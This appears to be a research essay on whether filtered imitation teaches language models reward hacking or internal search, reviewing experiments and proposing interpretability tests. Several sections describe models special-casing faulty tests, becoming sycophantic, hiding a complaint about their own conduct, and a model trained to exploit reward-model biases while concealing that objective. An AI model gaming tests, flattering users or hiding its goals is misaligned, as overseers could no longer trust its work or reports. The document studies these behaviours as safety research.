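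The solutions included written reasoning, but the filter checked only the code. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent included an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent identified one as wrong. In one example, the reasoning included a plan to return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy a faulty test, but the code correctly returned the largest. The code didn't contain the workaround, so the filter kept the example, and the student learned to imitate the plan as well. Of ten examples picked at random, the researchers considered seven innocent, two suspicious and one borderline.

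Azarbal and colleagues also trained students on solutions that all cheated. These students cheated most when trained without the instruction to cheat. When trained with it, they cheated only slightly more than students trained on honest solutions without it. One commenter called this comparison misleading, because a student trained with the instruction can learn to cheat only when told to.

### Why the student missed the filter's rule

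A student that matched the training data perfectly would never special-case its code, because none of the kept solutions did. The increase in cheating was therefore a failure to learn the filtered distribution, and one can see how it might arise by separating two influences on the data. Let "pass" be 1 for honest solutions and 0 for cheating ones. Ignoring the best-of-10 step, the probability of solution y in the training data, divided by its probability under the original model without the instruction, is proportional to

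[base(y given problem and instruction) / base(y given problem)] × pass(y).

The first factor comes from the instruction and favours solutions that discuss the tests. The second comes from the filter and rules out cheating code. The student learns from both factors together and cannot distinguish them.

Filtering can account for very little of what the model learns. Suppose the original model cheats 5 per cent of the time without the instruction. Learning never to cheat would then reduce its training loss by only about 0.05 nats per solution (−ln 0.95). Learning to write about tests at the rate found in the training data could easily reduce the loss by more.

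More writing about tests can then lead to more cheating. Suppose the original model states an intention to pass the tests in 10 per cent of its solutions, and cheats in 40 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest, or 5.8 per cent overall. If training raises the share of solutions stating that intention to 32 per cent, and lowers the cheating rate in those solutions only to 30 per cent, the overall rate rises to 11 per cent.

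This account also fits the results for three other OpenAI models, which Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, again without the instruction. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. A model that cheats 60 per cent of the time would reduce its loss by about 0.92 nats per solution if it learned to stop, so it has much more to learn from the filtered solutions than a model that rarely cheats. In every model, however, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it.

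*Subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, might explain part of the effect. It usually happens because the student and the model that wrote the data have the same base model. Azarbal and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the effect, since the data also affected other models. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the data, so subliminal learning may have added to it. A test on another company's models would be more convincing.

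One commenter suggested that the filter had changed the mix of problems. On a problem where cheating is awkward, a model told to cheat may only talk about cheating, so if the filter removes most of the problems where cheating is easy, the remaining data will contain a lot of this talk. Sampling ten solutions per problem makes such a shift less likely, because a model that cheats 80 per cent of the time still has an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one honest solution in ten independent attempts. The judge could also have missed subtle cheating, but the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

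The researchers had not trained on the code without the reasoning, which would most directly test whether the reasoning caused the effect. One commenter expected most of the effect to disappear. If it remained, the honest code itself would have to contain some trace of the instruction.

Turner sees the result as support for his earlier view that training strengthens the computations behind a rewarded action. But the reasoning was part of the text the student had to reproduce, so imitation alone would make that reasoning more common. The student could also cheat more without any internal search, because it had learned to mention the tests and already tended to special-case its code after doing so.

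### The same filter with different prompts

Using different prompts for sampling and training can make a flawed filter less harmful. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) sampled answers with a prompt that was neutral or discouraged bad behaviour, then trained the model on those answers with a prompt that was more tolerant of bad behaviour.

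In one experiment, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each request from GPT-4.1-mini. The requests included a description of how answers would be scored, for instance by their length or by certain keywords. A judge picked the answer that did best on this crude measure, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners. When the prompts for sampling and training were the same, the model learned to exploit the scoring, even if both prompts included an instruction not to. But when the researchers added a line to the training prompts inviting the model to overfit to the evaluation criteria, it exploited the scoring less than it had before training. This general invitation worked better than one describing the exact trick for each task.

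The formula for the cheating experiment suggests why. When a prompt invites the model to exploit the scoring, answers that do so are already more probable, so the training data raise their probability by a smaller factor. Training then does less to make the student more exploitative in general, and the student can instead learn to give these answers when invited. The filter used the same criterion in both cases, so what the student learned about exploiting the scoring depended heavily on the prompts.

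A similar result appeared over three rounds of filtered imitation, starting from the base model Qwen3-8B-Base. The scorer rewarded both good answers and sycophancy, meaning telling users what they want to hear. Students trained with the more tolerant prompts were less sycophantic than other students and gave answers of about the same quality, but they scored about 2 percentage points lower on a test of following precise instructions.

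Removing bad answers can also work well in some settings. *Countdown-Code* (2026) removed every solution that cheated from a training set, fine-tuned a model on the rest, and then trained it further by reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, while genuine success rose to about 78 per cent. *Steering RL Training* used a monitor that could identify every cheating attempt to exclude them from reinforcement learning, which also curbed cheating without loss of performance. These results are compatible with the increase in GPT-4o-mini's cheating if that increase came mainly from what the instruction had added to the honest solutions. Without such an instruction, an honest solution is less likely to include a plan to cheat.

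### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

A filter can also teach a general tendency to pursue high scores. In 2024, researchers tested this with repeated best-of-5 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by doing something the designers didn't intend, so they deliberately used flawed scoring rules. In one set of questions, the model scored a point for agreeing with the user's opinion, and in another for choosing the answer that the grader had said was worth the most points.

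The model reasoned in a scratchpad that the scorer didn't see. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best of five answers to 100 questions from each of four training sets. They then tested it on four different kinds of task and found that reward hacking had become 2.6 times as common on average. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point, when the model could hide an email complaining about its own conduct, to 19 points, when it could choose code that only special-cased the tests.

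The selection was strong. If the model initially chose a high-scoring option 20 per cent of the time, and the student copied the kept answers exactly, the student would choose that option in more than 99 per cent of the answers kept in the second round. Even with less exact copying, 15 rounds give plenty of opportunity to strengthen whatever helps across all the training sets.

The scratchpads suggest that the model learned to reason about how others would evaluate its answer and what the user believed, since it wrote about both more often after training. Such reasoning applies to many tasks, so it could explain why the hacking spread. The model could also use it to search in writing, by predicting each option's score and picking the option with the highest. But the researchers counted only how often the model considered evaluation, not whether it compared options. A simpler habit of choosing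 whatever the evaluator seemed to want would also produce these results.

Another of their experiments used one round of filtering and no scratchpad. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on 500 answers that agreed with the user and another on 500 unfiltered answers to the same kind of question. Many of the answers consisted only of the chosen option. The first copy scored higher than the second on every other task except choosing code and sorting emails. The filter's effect therefore spread to other tasks even though the data contained little reasoning to imitate. A general shift towards agreeing with people would be enough to cause this.

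Some of the increase in reward hacking on related tests may have had little to do with the selection criterion. Fine-tuning on helpful and honest answers also made it more common in most settings, perhaps by weakening the model's earlier safety training. At least half of the training questions offered a chance to hack, far more than in ordinary training data.

Later work found that how far learned cheating spreads to new tasks depends on the model. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on examples of minor cheating raised the rate of successful cheating on tasks where it would do serious harm from 28 to 78 per cent. GPT-4.1 generalised more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks had a similar structure, which would make transfer easier. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned models on some ways of exploiting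 coding problems and tested them on others, using about 750 problems and 26 types of exploit. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models cheated in the new ways much more readily than the Qwen 3 models, which got significantly better at the new exploits only when the prompt explicitly asked them to cheat.

If base models generalise so differently, the filter alone can't determine which behaviours spread. Some models can work out how to exploit a task without further training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* describes OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, that did so after repeatedly reflecting on earlier attempts within a single prompt. In such models, a filter that keeps successful exploits may mostly make an existing strategy more common.

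### A hidden objective learned partly from documents

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku to exploit invented biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. One of these biases was a supposed preference for recipes that contained chocolate. The model's training data included documents describing all the biases, but it was rewarded for exploiting only some of them. It also exploited some of the others, which could suggest that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, although the documents could also explain this.

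Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, in a way that helps separate the two influences. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases. After this step alone, its replies to an automated interviewer described the biases as influencing its answers. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that training on documents about reward hacking changed how often a model hacked, with most of the change occurring in the first 64 training steps.

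Sheshadri and colleagues then sampled six answers to each prompt. For four of them, they gave the model an instruction to maximise the reward model's score and a partly written plan for exploiting the biases. They discarded the plans, scored each finished answer by how many relevant biases it exploited, and kept the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring answers. They also tried to remove every example to which any of five test biases was relevant, so that the model would learn nothing about those five from the selection.

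They compared two ways of training on these answers. One was filtered imitation, which here meant ordinary imitation of the two highest-scoring answers out of six. The other was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model to make the better answer in a pair more probable relative to the worse one.

| Training after the documents | Biases rewarded by the selection | Test biases |
|---|---|---|
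| Imitation of high-scoring answers | Exploited more | Exploited less |
| DPO on high- and low-scoring answers | Exploited much more | Exploited much more |

Filtered imitation therefore made the model better at the behaviours the filter had rewarded, but did not give it a general aim of exploiting reward models. This is unusually direct evidence of what a model learns from filtered answers, because the model had already read documents that described what the rewarded behaviours had in common. It could have learned to apply everything it had read about what reward models score highly, but it seems to have learned specific habits instead.

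The fall on the test biases may have a less interesting cause, which Sheshadri and colleagues suggest themselves. Suppose one of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. If the researchers' classifier failed to notice that an answer contained a recipe, an ordinary recipe without chocolate could stay in the training data, and the student would learn to leave chocolate out by imitating it. In DPO, the better and worse answers would both lack chocolate, so this lesson would largely cancel out. The remaining difference would be that one answer exploited many biases and the other few. That contrast points more clearly to a general aim, and filtered imitation leaves it out.

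In the final model, which was trained with DPO and then taught to conceal its objective, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature shared across several biases. It became active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or encouraged people to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including text about machine learning. They did not switch the feature off to see whether the behaviour stopped, so it may accompany the exploitation without causing it.

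Exploiting the biases doesn't require internal search. The model can recognise a recipe and add chocolate, much as it would follow a list of instructions in its prompt. A harder test is to introduce a preference the model has never seen. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about an unrelated article. They checked whether the model followed the preference more often when the earlier article attributed it to reward models than when that article named someone else, such as a mathematician.

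In the Llama model, this difference increased only slightly, within statistical error. In the original Haiku model, it grew by 11 percentage points over training. Stored habits for particular biases can't explain that growth, because the model had to use a preference it had only just read about. But it could have followed a general rule of doing what reward models are said to like, without comparing possible answers. Its training also combined documents, imitation and reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from imitation.

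## Tests that could tell a search from a learned mapping

Suppose engineers train a language model to plan rail journeys by having it imitate the cheapest of 16 itineraries for each request. The model learns to write cheap itineraries, but it might do this by comparing several internally or by following learned rules about fares. To find out which, researchers can give it unusual requests and study what it writes, or examine and change its activations. Most of these tests can suggest a search where there is none or miss one that exists.

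### Behavioural tests

One test combines familiar constraints in a new way. The training requests may have included passengers who use wheelchairs and passengers who refuse night trains, but no wheelchair user who refuses night trains. A student that had memorised itineraries would fail on a request from such a passenger. A good learned mapping could pass by applying two rules at once, one that makes inaccessible stations less likely and one that makes night trains less likely.

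Another test blocks the usual route, for instance by closing a railway line. The closure is part of the request, so a learned mapping can use it like any other input. If the training data included many closures, the student may have learned which line usually replaces a closed one. The test is harder to pass without looking ahead if the usual replacement leads to a missed connection three trains later.

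Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, similarly varied the layout of a grid that the open model GPT-OSS-20B had to cross to reach a goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance. The model therefore probably had not memorised the layouts, but it could still have been following a rule such as "move towards the goal unless there is a wall", which would work just as well on a rotated grid.

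Researchers can also separate two criteria that always agreed in training. If the cheapest itineraries always had the fewest changes, a request where the two differ will show which one the student favours. It won't show how the student finds its answer, because a habit of avoiding changes and a search for the fewest changes can produce the same itinerary. In some of Arghal and colleagues' grids, the model needed a key to open a door. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves went towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but a habit like this could exist alongside a search.

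A cleaner version of this test keeps the situation the same and changes the goal. *EVOKE* (2026), which describes a way of training language-model agents, gives the example of a checkout page, where an agent has to place the order if its goal is to buy immediately but go back to the cart if its goal is to revise its selection. If each situation appears in training with only one goal, an agent can fit the data by learning a habitual next action for each situation. A student trained on a single filter can do the same, because every prompt in its training comes with the same goal. Its prompts may also have no way to specify a different criterion, in which case researchers would have to change the criterion inside the network.

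Finally, a network that searches should perform better when it has time for more sequential steps. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made the network wait before its first move. Six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent, and waiting longer than 16 steps helped slightly less. But the benefit of waiting did not track the number of positions that A* examined on the same levels. A network that kept improving a single plan, without comparing it with others, would also benefit from waiting.

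This test is hard to run on an ordinary transformer, which might use any extra tokens to search in the text it writes. Researchers can instead increase the number of loops in a looped transformer.

Failing a behavioural test doesn't rule out search, because a network can search well using wrong information. Arghal and colleagues used a probe to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. On average, about 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since the model had only four possible moves.

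### What probes can miss

In their survey of research on the internal workings of networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe many studies from 2016 to 2019 that catalogued what information activations contain. They warn that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from such findings. For example, if a probe on the train-planning student can predict the fare of the itinerary the student is about to write, then the student represents fares, but it may not use them to choose an itinerary.

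In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) gave four open models 144 simple games in which two players each pick one of two actions. For each game, they calculated the difference between the two actions' average payoffs against an opponent who picked at random. In all four models, a probe could decode from the activations which action had the higher average payoff.

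They then checked whether each model's choices followed its internal signal even when that signal differed from the true incentive. Only Qwen2.5-Instruct's choices reliably did. Its base version made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, and the probe worked almost as well on it, but its choices showed no such link. A filtered student and its base model could likewise behave the same way and give the same probe results while using the information differently.

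A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network lacks what the probe was looking for. Arghal and colleagues identified the contents of squares on an 11 by 11 grid with 39 per cent accuracy using a linear probe, and 76 per cent using a more flexible probe on the same activations. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues failed to find a value for each plan in the Sokoban network and concluded, with low confidence, that it did not search. A year later, they examined the same network's weights and found that the activations storing its routes also behave much like values.

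More flexible probes have a different problem, because they can compute the answer themselves or memorise it. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe directly on the Sokoban board, where it did far worse than on the network's activations. Arghal and colleagues used a probe that had to predict ten future moves at once, so it could not use its earlier predictions to compute later ones. One version predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance.

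Probing for rejected candidates gives more specific evidence of search than probing for the criterion. A network can represent a plan and follow it without having considered another, so researchers need to find options that it didn't take. This is difficult because the network's behaviour doesn't show what those options were. They may also disappear quickly. In one Sokoban level, the rejected route was gone within two steps, so a later probe would have found only the chosen one. *Searching for Search* notes that the candidates might not be complete solutions.

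### Changing the evaluation of one candidate

If a network compares candidates, making a rejected one look better should change its choice. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on a Sokoban network, making the negative values that erase blocked routes positive. In cases from 512 levels, the neighbouring part of the route then survived 85 per cent of the time in the channels for distant moves and 49 per cent of the time in the channels for imminent moves. In one level, the network planned a route through the wall.

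In another test, the network started with two partly completed routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route, which arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter route. The choice therefore depended on how the two routes compared.

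An intervention can also change the output through a signal that the network hardly uses. Ferraz and colleagues strengthened the incentive signal in the base version of Qwen2.5, whose choices normally showed little sign of depending on it. The model's preference still shifted towards the favoured action in all nine tested games where one action was better whatever the opponent did. The experiment showed that the signal could affect the choice, but not that it usually did.

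The intervention might also act directly on the words of the answer. When Ferraz and colleagues removed the part of their change that pointed towards one answer letter or the other, the effect almost disappeared in a late layer but remained in an earlier one. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the two Qwen models, but they did affect a Llama model, which makes the Llama results much harder to interpret.

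Interventions can also miss a mechanism that is spread across a network. Arghal and colleagues could change GPT-OSS-20B's moves only by replacing activations in all its layers at once. In Ma and Rui's study of rhyming in Gemma-3-27B, replacing the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect, and replacing the outputs of the three most relevant heads had almost none. Replacing five made the model switch to the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time.

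### Replacing the goal

Wentworth proposed a more ambitious intervention, called retargeting the search, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. If a network contains a general search routine that takes its goal as an input, researchers could find the network's own concept of what they want, such as what the user intends, and make that concept the routine's goal. This requires the network to have such a routine and its concepts to match ones that people use.

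Wentworth suggested changing a system's internal goal as a way of making AI systems safe, but it could also serve as a test. Researchers could replace "low fare" with "few changes" inside the train-planning student and see whether it starts writing itineraries with few changes. If it does so even for unusual journeys, some part of it can work towards different goals.

A learned mapping might pass this test too. If training included some requests for cheap journeys and others for simple ones, the student could have learned a set of rules for each. Changing the internal signal for the type of request would then switch the student from one set to the other without it comparing any itineraries.

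A student that does search might still fail this test. Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the heuristics guiding a search can be very specific to its goal, so researchers would have to replace them too. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, its rules for recognising winning positions and its stored endgame results would no longer help. Wentworth thought this was less of a problem because he expects many heuristics to carry over between goals.

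Researchers would also have to replace the right goal. A routine that breaks a problem into parts sets a smaller goal for each part, such as reaching a particular station by noon. Wentworth would replace only the overall goal, because replacing the smaller ones too would break the search. He also thinks people have a search routine that can take on new goals but mostly act without using it. A student network that worked the same way would respond to a new goal on some prompts and behave as before on others.

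### An experiment with routes and exits

A smaller task would make these tests easier to run. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* describes a project that studied how small language models search by training them to find the shortest paths through mazes. The hypothetical experiment below adapts this setup to filtered imitation.

Each prompt describes a small graph in which every route from the start involves three two-way choices, so eight routes lead to eight exits, each with a different price. The prices, the numbering of the points and the order of the list are new in every prompt. Each link also has a width, and in four out of five training graphs the widest links lead to the cheapest exit, so following them is a useful heuristic. Some prompts close a link and others bar lorries from an exit, but no training prompt does both.

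The base model is a looped transformer that writes each of a graph's eight routes equally often. For each graph, researchers sample 16 routes, keep the one whose exit has the lowest value, and train a student on the kept routes. They train a second student on one randomly picked route per graph, and others on the best of 4 and the best of 64 samples. All the students see the same graphs and write only the route, so they can't compare options in their written output.

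Without restrictions, the cheapest route wins unless every draw misses it, so its share of the training data is

1 − (7/8)^n.

That is 12.5 per cent for randomly kept routes, 41 per cent for best-of-4, 88 per cent for best-of-16 and more than 99.9 per cent for best-of-64.

The best-of-16 student might work in one of three ways. A heuristic student mostly follows wide links. A student with learned continuation values maps the pattern of links and prices directly to a value for each next move, without working out any route. A searching student scores several routes and follows the best one. The table uses invented numbers to show how the results might differ.

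| Test and what it measures (invented figures) | Heuristics | Learned continuation values | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary new graphs: reaches the cheapest exit | 70% | 84% | 86% |
| A closed link and a lorry ban together: reaches the cheapest permitted exit | 65% | 80% | 84% |
| Usual best route blocked: reaches the cheapest remaining exit | 63% | 80% | 84% |
| Widest links lead to expensive exits: reaches the cheapest exit | 4% | 77% | 84% |
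| Twice as many loops, on graphs with five forks per route: gain in success | 0 points | 4 points | 18 points |
| Probe for the criterion: says whether an exit is cheap | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Probe for rejected candidates: picks the cheaper of two unchosen routes (chance is 50%) | 54% | 64% | 90% |
| Unchosen route's internal score made the best: writes that route | 1% | 4% | 80% |
| Internal preference for low prices reversed: reaches the most expensive exit | 3% | 61% | 74% |

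The behavioural tests identify the heuristic student when widths and prices conflict, but they barely separate the other two students. The extra loops separate those two here, though a student that gradually improved a single route might gain as much from the loops as one that searched. The probe for low-priced exits succeeds on every student because the prompt contains the prices. Reversing the preference redirects two of the students, because learned values can depend on price as much as a search does.

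### The decisive measurement

In the test that best separates a search from the alternatives, researchers change the student's internal score for a route it didn't choose. Suppose the exits on the left have penalties of 2, 9, 10 and 11, and those on the right have penalties of 5, 6, 7 and 8. The student normally goes left, to the exit with a penalty of 2. Without changing the prompt, researchers make the internal score of the route to the exit with a penalty of 8 the best. They keep this change in place while the student writes the whole route.

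A searching student should turn right and continue to the exit that costs 8. The student with learned continuation values has no separate score for that route. If researchers raise the value it gives to turning right, it will turn right but then probably head for the exit that costs 5, because its later choices still depend on the real prices. Since both students should turn right, researchers have to check which exit the student reaches.

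Researchers also need to make sure they have found a route's score and not just a copy of its exit's price. A route's score should get worse when the exit becomes more expensive or when a link on the way to it closes, while a copy of the price would respond only to the first change. The score must also appear earlier in the network than the final scores for the next token, since changing those would change any language model's output, whether or not it searches.

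Researchers can also check the size of the change. The exit that costs 8 is the fifth cheapest, so an ideal best-of-16 student almost never goes there. If researchers raise its route's score to third place, an ideal searching student should write that route about 1 per cent of the time, rising to 11 per cent in second place and 88 per cent in first. If they then raise another route's score above it, the effect should mostly disappear. An intervention that only pushed the student towards certain words would be much less likely to produce this pattern.

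Researchers could find useful test cases by comparing the student with a weaker network, as Jenner and colleagues did in chess. Here, they could look for changes to a single price or link that alter the best-of-16 student's route but not the route of the student trained on randomly kept examples.

### Controls

Researchers should also run every test on the base model before fine-tuning. If changing a route's score also changes which route the base model picks, filtering didn't create the comparison between routes, though it may have changed which routes the comparison favours. The student trained on randomly kept routes shows what fine-tuning does when routes aren't selected by any criterion.

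Comparing students trained at different values of n shows whether the effect grows with the amount of selection, but each result should be judged against the ideal for that n. When researchers make the fifth-best route look best, an ideal searching student trained on best-of-4 should go from writing that route 4 per cent of the time to 41 per cent, and one trained on best-of-16 from almost zero to 88 per cent. The smaller rise doesn't mean that the best-of-4 student searches less, since its training data contain more routes that aren't the cheapest. For a student trained on randomly kept routes, the ideal figure is 12.5 per cent before and after the change, so the test can't detect a search whose result the student doesn't use.

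Random changes of the same size are another necessary control. In Bush and colleagues' experiment with short and long paths, random changes sent the Sokoban player down the long path about 30 per cent of the time, far less often than changes based on their probes. They also tested versions of the network saved during training and found that the probes became more accurate at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. In the route experiment, researchers could check whether changing a route's score starts to have an effect when the student begins to do well on graphs where widths are misleading.

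Researchers need to check the tests on networks they have built to search or not to search. They could set one network's weights by hand so that it scores all eight routes and picks the best, and another's so that it follows wide links. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the decisive test is positive for 90 per cent of the searching networks and 5 per cent of the others. If the probability that a student searches was 50 per cent before the test, a positive result would raise it to about 95 per cent and a negative result would lower it to about 10 per cent. If the test detected only half of the searching networks, a negative result would lower it only to about 34 per cent.

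Hand-built networks are probably easier to interpret than trained ones, so a test that works on them might still miss a search in a student. The Sokoban network is a more realistic check, because its search came from training and researchers have worked out much of how it operates. The value probe from 2024 would have failed this check.
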